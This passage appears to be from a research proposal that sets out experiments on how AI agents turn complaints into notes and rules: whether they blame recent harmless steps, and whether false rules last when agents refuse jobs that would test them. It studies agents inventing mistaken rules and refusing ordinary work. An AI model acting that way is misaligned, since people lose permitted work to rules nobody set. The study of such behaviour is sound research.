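If late complaints led to more notes about harmless steps, such as the summary, that would support the view that agents blame the steps closest in time to the complaint. The extra unusual events would help show whether agents assign blame from prior expectations or by comparing rates. Agents relying on prior expectations should still blame the deletion, while those comparing rates should often spread the blame to the finance team or the new tool. If agents that seldom got complaints mostly wrote no rule, that would support the pessimistic view. Letting only some agents refuse jobs would show whether false rules last because nothing tests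 them.

Some agents should keep complete records instead of notes, to separate the effects of the failure from the effects of writing it down. Others should do the same jobs but receive praise when the rest receive complaints. If the praised agents' notes are just as broad and just as often wrong about the cause, the problem lies in how agents generalise from single events and has little to do with punishment.
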